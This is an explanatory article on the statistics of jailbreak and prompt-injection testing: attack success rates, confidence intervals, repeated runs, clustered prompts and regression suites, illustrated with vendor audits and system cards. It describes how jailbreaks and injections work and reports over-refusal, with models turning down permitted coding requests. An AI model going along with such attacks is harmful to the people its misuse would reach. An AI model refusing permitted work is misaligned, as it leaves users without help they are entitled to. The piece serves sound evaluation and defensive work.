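# Measuring Jailbreak Block Rates with Small Fixed Attack Suites

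## What a small attack suite measures

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing working malware or helping with a weapon. The attacker is the user, who keeps the harmful request but changes how it is presented, for example by giving the model a fictional role, disguising the request's purpose, or spreading it over several messages. A prompt injection comes from a third party, who hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. Jailbreaks and prompt injections need separate tests, but testers count the results in the same way, and some of the most fully reported numbers come from prompt-injection tests.

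Testers measure how well a model resists jailbreaks by running a set of attack prompts and counting how many succeed. A set that stays the same across models and versions is called an attack suite. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that get the harmful result, and the block rate is the share that fail. Published rates often come from a few dozen to a few thousand prompts, a tiny fraction of the ways a person could phrase an attack.

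### An audit with 37 prompts

In February 2025 Holistic AI, a London company that sells software for auditing AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet a few days after Anthropic released it. The suite held 37 known jailbreak prompts, and the examples the company names are widely circulated role-play prompts. A language model classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and human reviewers checked the classifications. Claude blocked all 37 prompts, as OpenAI's o1 had before it, while DeepSeek's R1 blocked 12 and xAI's Grok-3 blocked one. Two weeks later the company added OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which blocked 36, according to Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library*.

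Each prompt in a suite of 37 accounts for 2.7 percentage points, so the difference between GPT-4.5's 97.3% and o1's 100% is one prompt. Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025) described o1 as "only slightly better", which is fair, though a single response may not support even that. In that response, which appears in Holistic AI's *ChatGPT 4.5 Jailbreaking & Red Teaming Analysis*, GPT-4.5 took on the persona specified in the prompt and greeted the user cheerfully, but gave no harmful information. Holistic AI counted it as a failure because the model should not have adopted the persona at all.

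The audit's headline figures are easy to misread because they also cover prompts that weren't jailbreaks. Lazzaro (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* that Claude also received 200 prompts on sensitive topics. In the GPT-4.5 audit, Holistic AI describes these as 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, and links to the paper behind JailbreakBench, a public test set. R1 scored 89% safe on all 237 prompts but blocked only 32% of the 37 jailbreaks. The overall score is much higher because it includes the other 200 prompts, which produced only 2 of R1's 27 unsafe answers.

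Holistic AI ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in "thinking mode", in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, with a limit of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The company chose this setting to make the comparison with o1 and R1 fair, since both of those models reason before answering. It reported no run with thinking off, so the perfect score applies only to Claude with thinking on, and the audit doesn't show how much the thinking contributed.

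Holistic AI ran this audit on the platform it sells, told enterprises that they could deploy the model "with confidence", and ended with an invitation to book a demonstration. The five models date from early 2025, and their developers have since moved on to newer ones. The audit is still a useful example because it is simple. It used one short list, ran it once per model as far as the counts show, and reported a fraction that any reader can check.

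### From prompt to rate

When a tester sends an attack from a suite to a commercial chatbot, the result depends on which parts of the product are switched on. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, may check the prompt first. The model then reads the prompt, reasons about it if the setting allows, and begins to answer or declines. Other classifiers may check the answer as the model writes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a system like this. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which can block the response. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity and can pause the text before the user sees more of it.

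A harmful answer can thus be prevented by the model's own refusal or by a classifier. "Block rate" usually covers both, though the two can differ a good deal. OpenAI ran its fixed jailbreak prompts on Astra without the production safeguards, so the resulting rates measure the model's own refusals. For the same system card, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on. That version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, counting both full blocks and answers that a panel of models judged to have no substance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 instead uses "blockrates" to mean the share of cybersecurity traffic that the classifiers stop. Some of that traffic is legitimate defensive work, for which a lower rate is better. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety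 index for comparing models, also separates refusals by the API (the interface through which programs reach a model) from refusals by the model.

A judge decides whether each attack worked based on the model's response. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and it needs a rule for what counts as success. Holistic AI counted an attack as successful if the model adopted a persona. In its tests with attackers who adapt over several messages, OpenAI scored responses by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request. Judges make mistakes under either rule, and those mistakes affect the measured block rate.

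The tally itself is simple. If *n* attacks produce *s* successes and *b* blocks, then

ASR = *s*/*n* and block rate = *b*/*n*.

The block rate equals 1 − ASR only when the judge counts every response as either a successful attack or a block (*s* + *b* = *n*). If 30 of 37 responses are refusals, four are harmful and three are garbled, the ASR is 10.8%. The block rate is 81.1% if only refusals count as blocks, and 89.2% if all non-harmful responses do. Either definition is acceptable, but a comparison between two models needs to use the same one for both.

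A model that declined every request would score 100% on any attack suite but be useless. Testers therefore also give the model harmless requests and measure over-refusal, the share of these that it turns down. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones in a coding tool. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.37% versus 89.00%) but completed fewer of the permitted ones (91.55% versus 99.82%). OpenAI similarly warns that some of the higher robustness scores of its small model GPT-6 Luna may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

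Reports should describe the reasoning mode as carefully as the safeguards. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic pools runs with thinking on and off for some API tests, reports only thinking-on results for its consumer chatbot, and reports the two settings separately in a prompt-injection test. Pooling is legitimate, but it hides any difference between the settings. OpenAI claims that reasoning helps its models resist attempts to get around safety rules, and testing that claim calls for running the same prompts in both settings.

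### Attempts and scenarios

An attempt is one run of one attack. A scenario is one test case, such as a particular harmful task in a particular setting, and a tester may make many attempts at it. The success rate per attempt can be very different from the success rate per scenario.

Anthropic reports success rates both per attempt and per scenario for a prompt-injection test in coding environments. An automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. Against Claude Opus 5, with thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). A reader who sees only the first figure will think the system is much safer than a reader who sees only the second.

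It is tempting to convert one rate into the other. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.0056 and *k* = 200, the formula gives about 67%, or 27 of the 40 scenarios. The actual number was 13, because the roughly 45 successful attempts were concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak. A tester who wants the scenario-level rate therefore has to count the scenarios with at least one successful attempt.

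Anthropic repeated the same test with an added layer of probes, classifiers that inspect incoming material for planted instructions. For the older Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on, the attempt-level ASR fell from 7.03% to 2.09%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 23 to 15. The model was the same in both runs, so the drop shows the effect of the probes. Comparing one model's results without probes to another model's results with them would mix that effect with differences between the models.

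### How large the suites are

Research on jailbreaks often uses three public datasets, all from 2024. JailbreakBench (Chao et al.) has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, StrongREJECT (Souly et al.) has 313 forbidden prompts, and HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) has 510 harmful behaviours. These are mainly lists of what an attacker might want, and a tester combines them with attack methods. Combining 100 requests with 10 methods makes 1,000 prompts, but they still cover only 100 requests and 10 methods.

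| Suite | What it lists | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI, 2025 audit | Jailbreak prompts | 37 |
| Anthropic, prompt injection in coding | Scenarios | 40, with 200 attempts each |
| Anthropic, misuse of a coding agent | Harmful requests | 61, run 10 times each |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 100 |
| Anthropic, misuse of computer-use tools | Harmful tasks | 112 |
| Anthropic, election integrity | Harmful requests | 300 |
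| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | 313 |
| HarmBench | Harmful behaviours | 510 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, as run for Anthropic | Prompt-injection attacks | 1,130 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, as run for OpenAI | Prompt-injection attacks | 1,810 |

The last two rows are versions of one benchmark. The larger version has attacks from a later round of the competition that supplied them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of results. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's published figures and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's. The setups may also have differed in other ways, including their safeguards. Each document therefore gives a prompt-injection rate for GPT-5.6 Sol that applies only to the attack list and setup used.

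### A rate without its sample size

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error, so the suite could hold 47 prompts or 4,700. Holistic AI's figure of 36 out of 37 at least lets readers see how little data there is.

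Two days later, OpenAI published the system card, which supplies much of the missing information. It gives 95% confidence intervals (ranges of true rates compatible with the result) of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak sections still don't give the number of prompts. The interval widths suggest a few hundred per category, perhaps 330 to 380, if OpenAI ran each prompt once and treated the prompts as independent.

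The card also explains where the prompts came from, which matters more for the gap between the two models than the sample size does. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to beat its past GPT models. It says that low scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore to be expected and do not represent performance on real traffic. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, a sensible check on whether Astra had merely learned the habits of the attackers it was trained against. So the 32.5-point gap is probably a real improvement on these prompts, but part of its size comes from selecting prompts that were hard for the older models. Oddly, the cyber result is the least favorable to Astra of the five categories in the table. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of prompts in the other four, and the gaps there are wider.

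Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) went through a successor's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What people use a suite for

Testers use the same list of prompts for different purposes. One is to estimate a rate. The 37 prompts, or the few hundred behind the Astra figure, are treated as a sample from a larger population of similar attacks, and the sample's size and selection affect how closely it can estimate the rate in that population. Another is regression testing, in which a developer reruns known attacks after every change to see whether an old weakness has come back. The prompts don't need to represent a larger population for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists regression testing separately from its new rounds of automated attacks on Astra.

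The most ambitious use of a small attack suite is to judge how secure a model is against real attackers, who can see an attack fail and then change it. Holistic AI used its 37 prompts this way when it called Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most secure model it had tested. OpenAI's results for Astra and its safeguards show how this use differs from regression testing. OpenAI reports that rerunning historical jailbreaks revealed no material regressions, but searching for new techniques revealed further jailbreaks that it then had to mitigate.

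## The case for treating a block rate as an estimate with an error margin

A tester with 37 prompts can't reliably tell a model that blocks 99% of attacks from one that blocks 95%, since the 95% model would still block all 37 about 15% of the time. But 37 prompts are enough to spot a model with serious problems. DeepSeek's R1 failed to block 25 of the 37 attacks in Holistic AI's audit, which puts its attack success rate on attacks of that kind between about 51% and 80%. A model that blocks nearly everything would be very unlikely to score that badly by chance.

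The argument for small suites is that a rough estimate is still useful if the tester reports its margin of error. Small suites also allow careful review, because a person can read 37 responses closely but not 5,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that tests of advanced abilities increasingly hold only tens or hundreds of examples because expert labels are expensive. One set of 510 annotated contracts cost about $2 million.

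*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the standard guide to reporting this uncertainty. Its main advice is to treat a model test as an experiment and report the number of questions and a standard error beside every score. Bowyer and colleagues agree that scores need error bars, but they argue that the usual way to calculate them, which Miller recommends, fails on small tests. Their objection is especially relevant to jailbreak tests because the suites are small and block rates are often close to 100%, where that method works worst.

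### The binomial model

Suppose a tester draws *n* attacks at random from a large pool and runs each one once. Let *p* be the ASR the tester would get from running the whole pool. The number of successful attacks, *s*, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*s*) = C(*n*, *s*) × *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* attacks out of *n*. The natural estimate of *p* is the observed rate, *s*/*n*. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

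√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

Random draws with one run each produce a binomial count even if some attacks succeed almost every time and others almost never. The draws do have to be independent, which means that once *p* is known, the result of one attack doesn't help predict the result of another. Ten lightly edited copies of one prompt are not independent draws.

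### Four intervals for 37 out of 37

The most common 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed rate used in place of *p* to calculate the standard error. This normal interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell-shaped normal curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet blocked all 37 prompts in the Holistic AI audit, so its observed ASR and estimated standard error were both zero. Its normal interval therefore runs from 0% to 0%, which implies no uncertainty after only 37 prompts. GPT-4.5 failed once, and its normal interval runs from −2.5% to 7.9%, which includes impossible negative rates.

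Bowyer and colleagues checked the normal interval on simulated tests with known true rates. They drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

That figure averages over every possible true rate, and coverage is much worse at the low rates a jailbreak tester hopes to see. If the true ASR is 1%, a suite of 100 prompts will produce no successes 37% of the time. When that happens, the normal interval has zero width and excludes the true rate, so it covers the true rate at most 63% of the time.

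Three other methods avoid the collapse. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every candidate rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at *p*. Solving for *p* gives

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *r* is the observed rate and *z* = 1.96.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the ASR at which the chance of a result at or below the observed one is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the ASR at which the chance of a result at or above it is 2.5%. With no successes in 37 attempts, the upper limit solves (1 − *p*)^37 = 0.025, which gives 9.5%. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true ASR at least 95% of the time, whatever its value, but they are wider than necessary on average.

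A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes the tester's beliefs before the test. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*), and the interval is its middle 95%. A tester who accepts the prior can say that the ASR has a 95% chance of lying inside the interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

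| 95% interval for the ASR | 0 successes in 37 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 1 success in 37 (GPT-4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −2.5% to 7.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 9.4% | 0.5% to 13.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 9.5% | 0.1% to 14.2% |
| Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.1% to 9.3% | 0.6% to 13.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, since both came close to their nominal coverage at every sample size. SciPy, a standard Python library, calculates all three alternatives to the normal interval in a line or two of code, so convenience is no reason to use the normal interval. For the perfect score, all three alternatives allow an ASR as high as about 9%, or a block rate as low as about 91%, so the choice among them barely matters.

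A developer whose last five models all had ASRs below 1% could argue for a prior concentrated near zero. This would give a much tighter interval, but readers who doubted the prior would also have to doubt the interval. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the test results alone determine the error bars, and a company reporting on its own product has an even better reason to do so.

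### How many prompts a claim needs

The upper limit for a perfect score has a shortcut. If the ASR is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A one-sided 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 37 prompts it gives 8.1%, and the exact calculation gives 7.8%. The bound is lower than the 9.5% in the table because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while a one-sided upper bound allows the full 5% on one side. Either is valid, but the tester should choose before seeing the result and report which one was used.

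The same calculation, run in reverse, gives the number of prompts needed to support a claim. The last column shows how much one successful attack increases that number.

| Claim, with one-sided 95% confidence | Prompts needed with no successes | Prompts needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| ASR below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| ASR below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| ASR below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Holistic AI's 37 prompts were too few to show an ASR below 5%, even if the model blocked all of them. Blocking all 313 StrongREJECT prompts would barely support a claim of less than 1%, if those prompts counted as independent draws. Blocking all 510 HarmBench behaviours would fall far short of supporting a claim of less than 0.1%.

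A model can also meet the target and still fail the test. One with a true ASR of 0.5% meets a target of "below 1%", but it would get through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. Unless the model's true ASR is far below the target, a tester needs a much longer list of prompts to have a good chance of confirming a true claim.

When some attacks succeed, the interval depends on both the rate and the sample size. These are 95% Wilson intervals:

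| Measured ASR | 40 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 0.4% |
| 10% | 4.0% to 23.1% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 50% | 35.2% to 64.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 46.9% to 53.1% |

At a measured ASR of 10%, the interval is 19 points wide with 40 prompts, 12 with 100 and about 4 with 1,000. Forty prompts are enough to distinguish a system that rarely fails from one that fails half the time, but too few to justify quoting a block rate to one decimal place.

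### More prompts or more repeats

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Testers therefore often run each prompt several times. These extra runs don't require writing new prompts, but they reduce the error less than the same number of new prompts would.

Miller explains why by splitting the variance of a score in two. Between-prompt variance exists because some prompts succeed more often than others. Within-prompt variance exists because one prompt can give different results on different runs. If a tester runs *n* prompts *K* times each, the variance of the average is

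(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance/*K*) / *n*.

Repeating the same prompts reduces only the within-prompt variance, while adding new prompts also reduces the between-prompt variance. In Miller's worked example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes the between-question variance 1/12 and the within-question variance 1/6. Two runs of each question cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

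In a 2026 test of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic ran 61 malicious prompts 10 times each, and Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the time. The results table gives no margin of error, although other tables in the same document do. According to its caption, the best scores were highlighted without taking the margin of error into account.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979. If ten runs of one prompt are no more alike than runs of ten different prompts, all 610 runs count as independent, and the standard error is √(0.0979/610), or 1.3 points. If each prompt always gives the same result, nine of its ten runs add no information, and the standard error is √(0.0979/61), or 4.0 points. The 95% Wilson intervals for these two cases are 86% to 91% and 79% to 95%. Either case could produce the published average, so a reader can't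 work out the margin from that average alone.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If half the variance lies between prompts, the standard error is 3.0 points. It would have been 4.0 if each prompt had been run only once, and would still be 2.8 with unlimited repeats. Running 610 different prompts once each would have reduced it to 1.3 with the same number of runs, but would have required writing many more prompts.

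Anthropic could easily settle this, because it has the results for each prompt. Miller's method is to average the ten runs of each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the 61 averages. He warns against pooling all the runs as if they were independent. The 89.00% figure also doesn't correspond to a whole number of refusals out of 610 (543 refusals would be 89.02%), so Anthropic may have dropped some runs or averaged them in some other way.

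Miller advises against trying to avoid the problem by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero turns every question into a certain success or a certain failure. The variance of a single pass stays at 1/4, but all of it now lies between questions, where repeats can't reduce it. The tester is also then measuring the model at a setting its users may not have. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at zero temperature. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 58.5% of the time.

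The clear advantage of repeats is that they can uncover failures too rare for a single pass to catch. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to an older open model. In the baseline test, a language-model judge found no harmful answers. When they collected 100 answers to each request, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The two results are compatible, because zero successes in 50 attempts leaves room for an ASR of 7% per attempt, and the second result could come from as few as 25 harmful answers among 5,000, or 0.5%. The experiment is small, and taking the worst of 100 answers gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for the differences they report. Still, an interval for the success rate per attempt shouldn't reassure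 anyone about an attacker who can repeat a request many times.

### When the same prompt gets different verdicts

In the same paper, *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues go further and argue that published ASRs are systematically inflated. They noticed that a jailbreak prompt from a method with a reported ASR of 80% might work on only five of ten consecutive attempts. To study this, they ran four automated attack methods against five open models and asked a judge model for repeated verdicts. They compared the usual rule, which counts one harmful verdict as a success, with a stricter rule that requires ten harmful verdicts out of ten.

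The stricter rule lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that Monteuuis and colleagues tried. For one attack method, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The judge caused the drop. When they set its temperature to zero, it gave the same verdict every time and the drop disappeared. This part of the experiment therefore shows that the judge was unstable, but it provides little evidence about whether the attacked models were unstable too.

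Calling the usual single-pass ASR "inflated" is also too strong. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten responses, of which seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline, each with a 50% chance of being judged harmful on any pass. A single pass can give an ASR anywhere from 70% to 100%, with an average of 85% over many passes, so it is a noisy but fair estimate of how often the judge returns a harmful verdict. The ten-out-of-ten rule counts only the responses judged harmful on every pass, and gives 70% almost every time. A defender might care more about the single-pass estimate, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

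A tester who selects prompts because they worked once, then reports that first success as the rate, overestimates the attack success rate. Some of those prompts worked by luck, so a rerun will find a lower rate. In the Qualcomm experiments, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row to accept a prompt, rather than one, raised the accepted prompts' later attack success rate under the strict rule by 12 to 30 points.

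The paper's error margins may be too narrow. The appendix bases them on 5,000 runs (1,000 prompts with five random seeds each), but the main text mentions a set of 10 prompts. The rates it quotes, such as 96%, 80%, 86% and 32%, are all multiples of 2 points, which is what 10 prompts with five seeds would produce. For an ASR of 96%, 5,000 independent runs would give an interval about 1 point wide, while 50 would give one about 12 points wide. Even 50 overstates the sample size, because runs of the same prompt aren't independent. The printed Wilson formula also contains an extra division that makes intervals slightly too narrow. None of this undermines the finding about the judge's temperature, which is consistent across all the combinations, but the exact sizes of the drops are much less certain than the paper's formula implies.

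### Prompts that share a source

Ten runs of one prompt resemble each other, and so do ten prompts built from one attack method. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. With *m* prompts in each cluster, the variance of the average is larger than the binomial formula gives by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is zero, the grouping doesn't matter. If ρ is 1, each cluster is worth a single prompt. (The formula for repeats is the same thing, with the ten runs of a prompt as the cluster.)

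Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score varies when questions share templates, using a set of maths questions in which each template produces many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 questions and recorded a small model's score. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 different templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates and 10 variants of each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, because their formula doesn't account for templates. When the questions came from only 10 templates, the intervals contained the true score about half the time.

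The effect of clustering varies a lot from one test to another. In the maths set, ρ was about 0.74, so the design effect for 10 variants per template is 7.7, and 100 questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones. In software tasks that Qiu grouped by project, ρ was only about 0.04, and taking 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Miller found that allowing for clusters in three reading and maths tests multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3.

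These were tests of ability, and ρ could be quite different for jailbreak suites. It may well be high among prompts that share an attack method, since training a model to resist a method should affect most prompts that use it. Even a low ρ would matter in a large suite. If a suite crosses 100 harmful requests with 10 attack methods, each method accounts for 100 prompts. A ρ of 0.1 within methods then gives a design effect of 10.9, so the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. Accounting for clustering by request as well would usually reduce that number further.

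Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how similar the results within each cluster are. It works well only with many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow on small simulated tests, and that only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in came close to the right coverage. Qiu resampled whole clusters from the test results, which gave 85% coverage with 10 maths templates, 53% with two software projects, and none with one project. A suite with a single attack method contains no information about how much methods differ.

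The missing information can come from earlier tests. Qiu estimated ρ from other questions or from systems already tested, and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. On the software tasks, results from three earlier systems predicted the spread in scores for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten. A developer that has run one attack suite on several generations of models already has such data. But the new model could be unusual, and ρ varied considerably between systems in Qiu's data.

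### Which attacks the interval covers

The main objection to error margins on attack suites is that the prompts aren't a random sample of anything. Miller's framework treats test questions as draws from a larger "super-population", which he describes as hypothetical and unseen. That assumption is tolerable for school maths, but people assemble attack suites from prompts that became famous, beat a particular model, or were easy to generate. Holistic AI's famous prompts were the ones developers were most likely to have trained against, so they probably understate the ASR of fresh attacks. The prompts that OpenAI's attackers wrote to beat its older models have the opposite bias. No interval formula corrects for either bias, and adding more prompts from the same source only narrows the interval around a biased estimate.

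Defenders of error margins can accept this and reply that the tester has to state what the interval is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), centers on the distinction between "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a test's fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The usual standard error, which divides by √*n*, is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed set.

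For an attack suite, the fixed-set question is what would happen if the tester reran the same prompts on the same model. Only within-prompt variance matters then, so the standard error is the square root of that variance divided by the total number of runs. The Claude Code test gives quite different answers to the two questions:

| Share of the variance that lies between prompts | Standard error for reruns of the same 61 prompts | Standard error for a wider population of such prompts |
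|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Half | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| All | 0 points | 4.0 points |

In the bottom row, Anthropic would know its model's exact refusal rate on the 61 prompts, but would know the rate for the wider population of prompts only to within about 8 points either way. Even the figures in the right-hand column are valid only if the 61 prompts resemble a random draw from that population.

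If each run is independent, the 9.5% limit for 37 out of 37 applies to the average ASR over many reruns of the same list. Suppose the prompts have different chances of success, with an average of *a*. The chance that all 37 fail is then at most (1 − *a*)^37, however the chances are spread. The limit therefore requires no assumption about where the prompts came from. To apply it to other jailbreaks, Holistic AI would have had to draw its prompts at random from them.

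A tester can arrange a random draw by defining the pool first. A company with an archive of 5,000 past attacks could pick 300 at random, and the interval would then apply to the whole archive. If the archive held only 400 attacks, the standard error would be half as large, because drawing 300 of 400 without replacement multiplies it by √(1 − 300/400). Qiu found that leaving out corrections of this kind made predictions of the spread in scores wrong by 13% to 35%. OpenAI's interval for GPT-6 Astra similarly applies to prompts from OpenAI's own attacker models, not to what human attackers will come up with after the release.

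Keller and colleagues also recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. On results from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires extra assumptions. It also shows whether a score varies mainly between questions or between runs. The models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but in the first task, repeated answers to the same question were more consistent and the questions differed more from one another. More questions would therefore help most with the first task, and more repeats with the second. The method is less useful on a suite where nearly every attack fails, because a prompt that never works on any model provides little information about how hard it is to resist.

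Testers don't always make clear which of the two quantities they mean. In another test from the Opus 5 document, Anthropic ran 12 election-related scenarios ten times each, varying the personas and conversation lengths, and reported that the model responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations, with a margin of 4 points. The table doesn't define the margin. A 95% margin would be about 5 points if the 120 conversations were independent, and about 16 if each scenario always turned out the same way. The reported 4 points is plausible for rerunning the same 12 scenarios, but too small for election misuse in general.

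## The case for keeping a fixed suite as a regression test

Suppose a developer finds 100 prompts that get harmful answers from its model and trains the next version to refuse them. Rerunning the same 100 prompts on each later version shows whether the fixes still hold. This result is useful even if nobody writes another attack like those 100. The case for regression testing is that this is the best use of a fixed suite, and that problems with published block rates start when testers try to infer more than this from the results.

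Old jailbreaks can still work on new models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unmodified on the model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A suite containing that one prompt would have exposed the weakness before release.

### From software bugs to jailbreaks

Programmers rerun old tests after changing a program, often to make sure that a bug they fixed hasn't returned. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that people who build products on language models should do the same but define failure differently. In ordinary software, one failed test points to a bug, but updating a language model nearly always makes some answers worse, even if most get better.

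Ma and colleagues had five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 label online comments as toxic or not, and treated each pair of versions as an update. Across the updates, 10.9% of labels went from right to wrong. When overall accuracy improved, at least one previously correct label still went wrong 87.9% of the time. Random variation explains only part of this, because in 63.8% of the regressions the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

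In a set of discussions among programmers, the new errors were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which accounted for 90% of the regressions but only 42.5% of the set. An overall score can hide a change like that, so Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases, called "slices", and raising an alarm only when a slice's score changes by more than a set threshold. In a jailbreak suite, a slice could be all the prompts that share an attack method or a subject.

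Slices make sense for a toxicity filter, where one wrong label is one mistake among thousands. They are less suitable for the worst jailbreaks, because anyone can copy a single working prompt and use it for many harmful requests. A developer has good reason to test those prompts individually and use slices for the rest.

Updates can also change behavior unrelated to what the developer meant to change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice. Both became more willing to comply with harmful requests on other subjects, and the shift was far larger than after training on correct advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior didn't move, although two showed clear shifts. Kaplan caused the drift on purpose, so the experiment shows that side effects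 can happen but not how often a routine fix produces them.

A more ordinary side effect is over-refusal. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, Anthropic raised the refusal rate on its 61 malicious coding prompts from 76.60% to 92.37%, but the share of permitted requests that the model completed fell from 97.33% to 91.55%. A regression suite with no harmless requests would have shown only the improvement in refusing malicious ones.

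### When the model changes without notice

A company that uses a model through an API may not know when the provider has changed it. According to Ma and colleagues, by November 2023 OpenAI had twice replaced the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" without making the change visible to the developers who used it.

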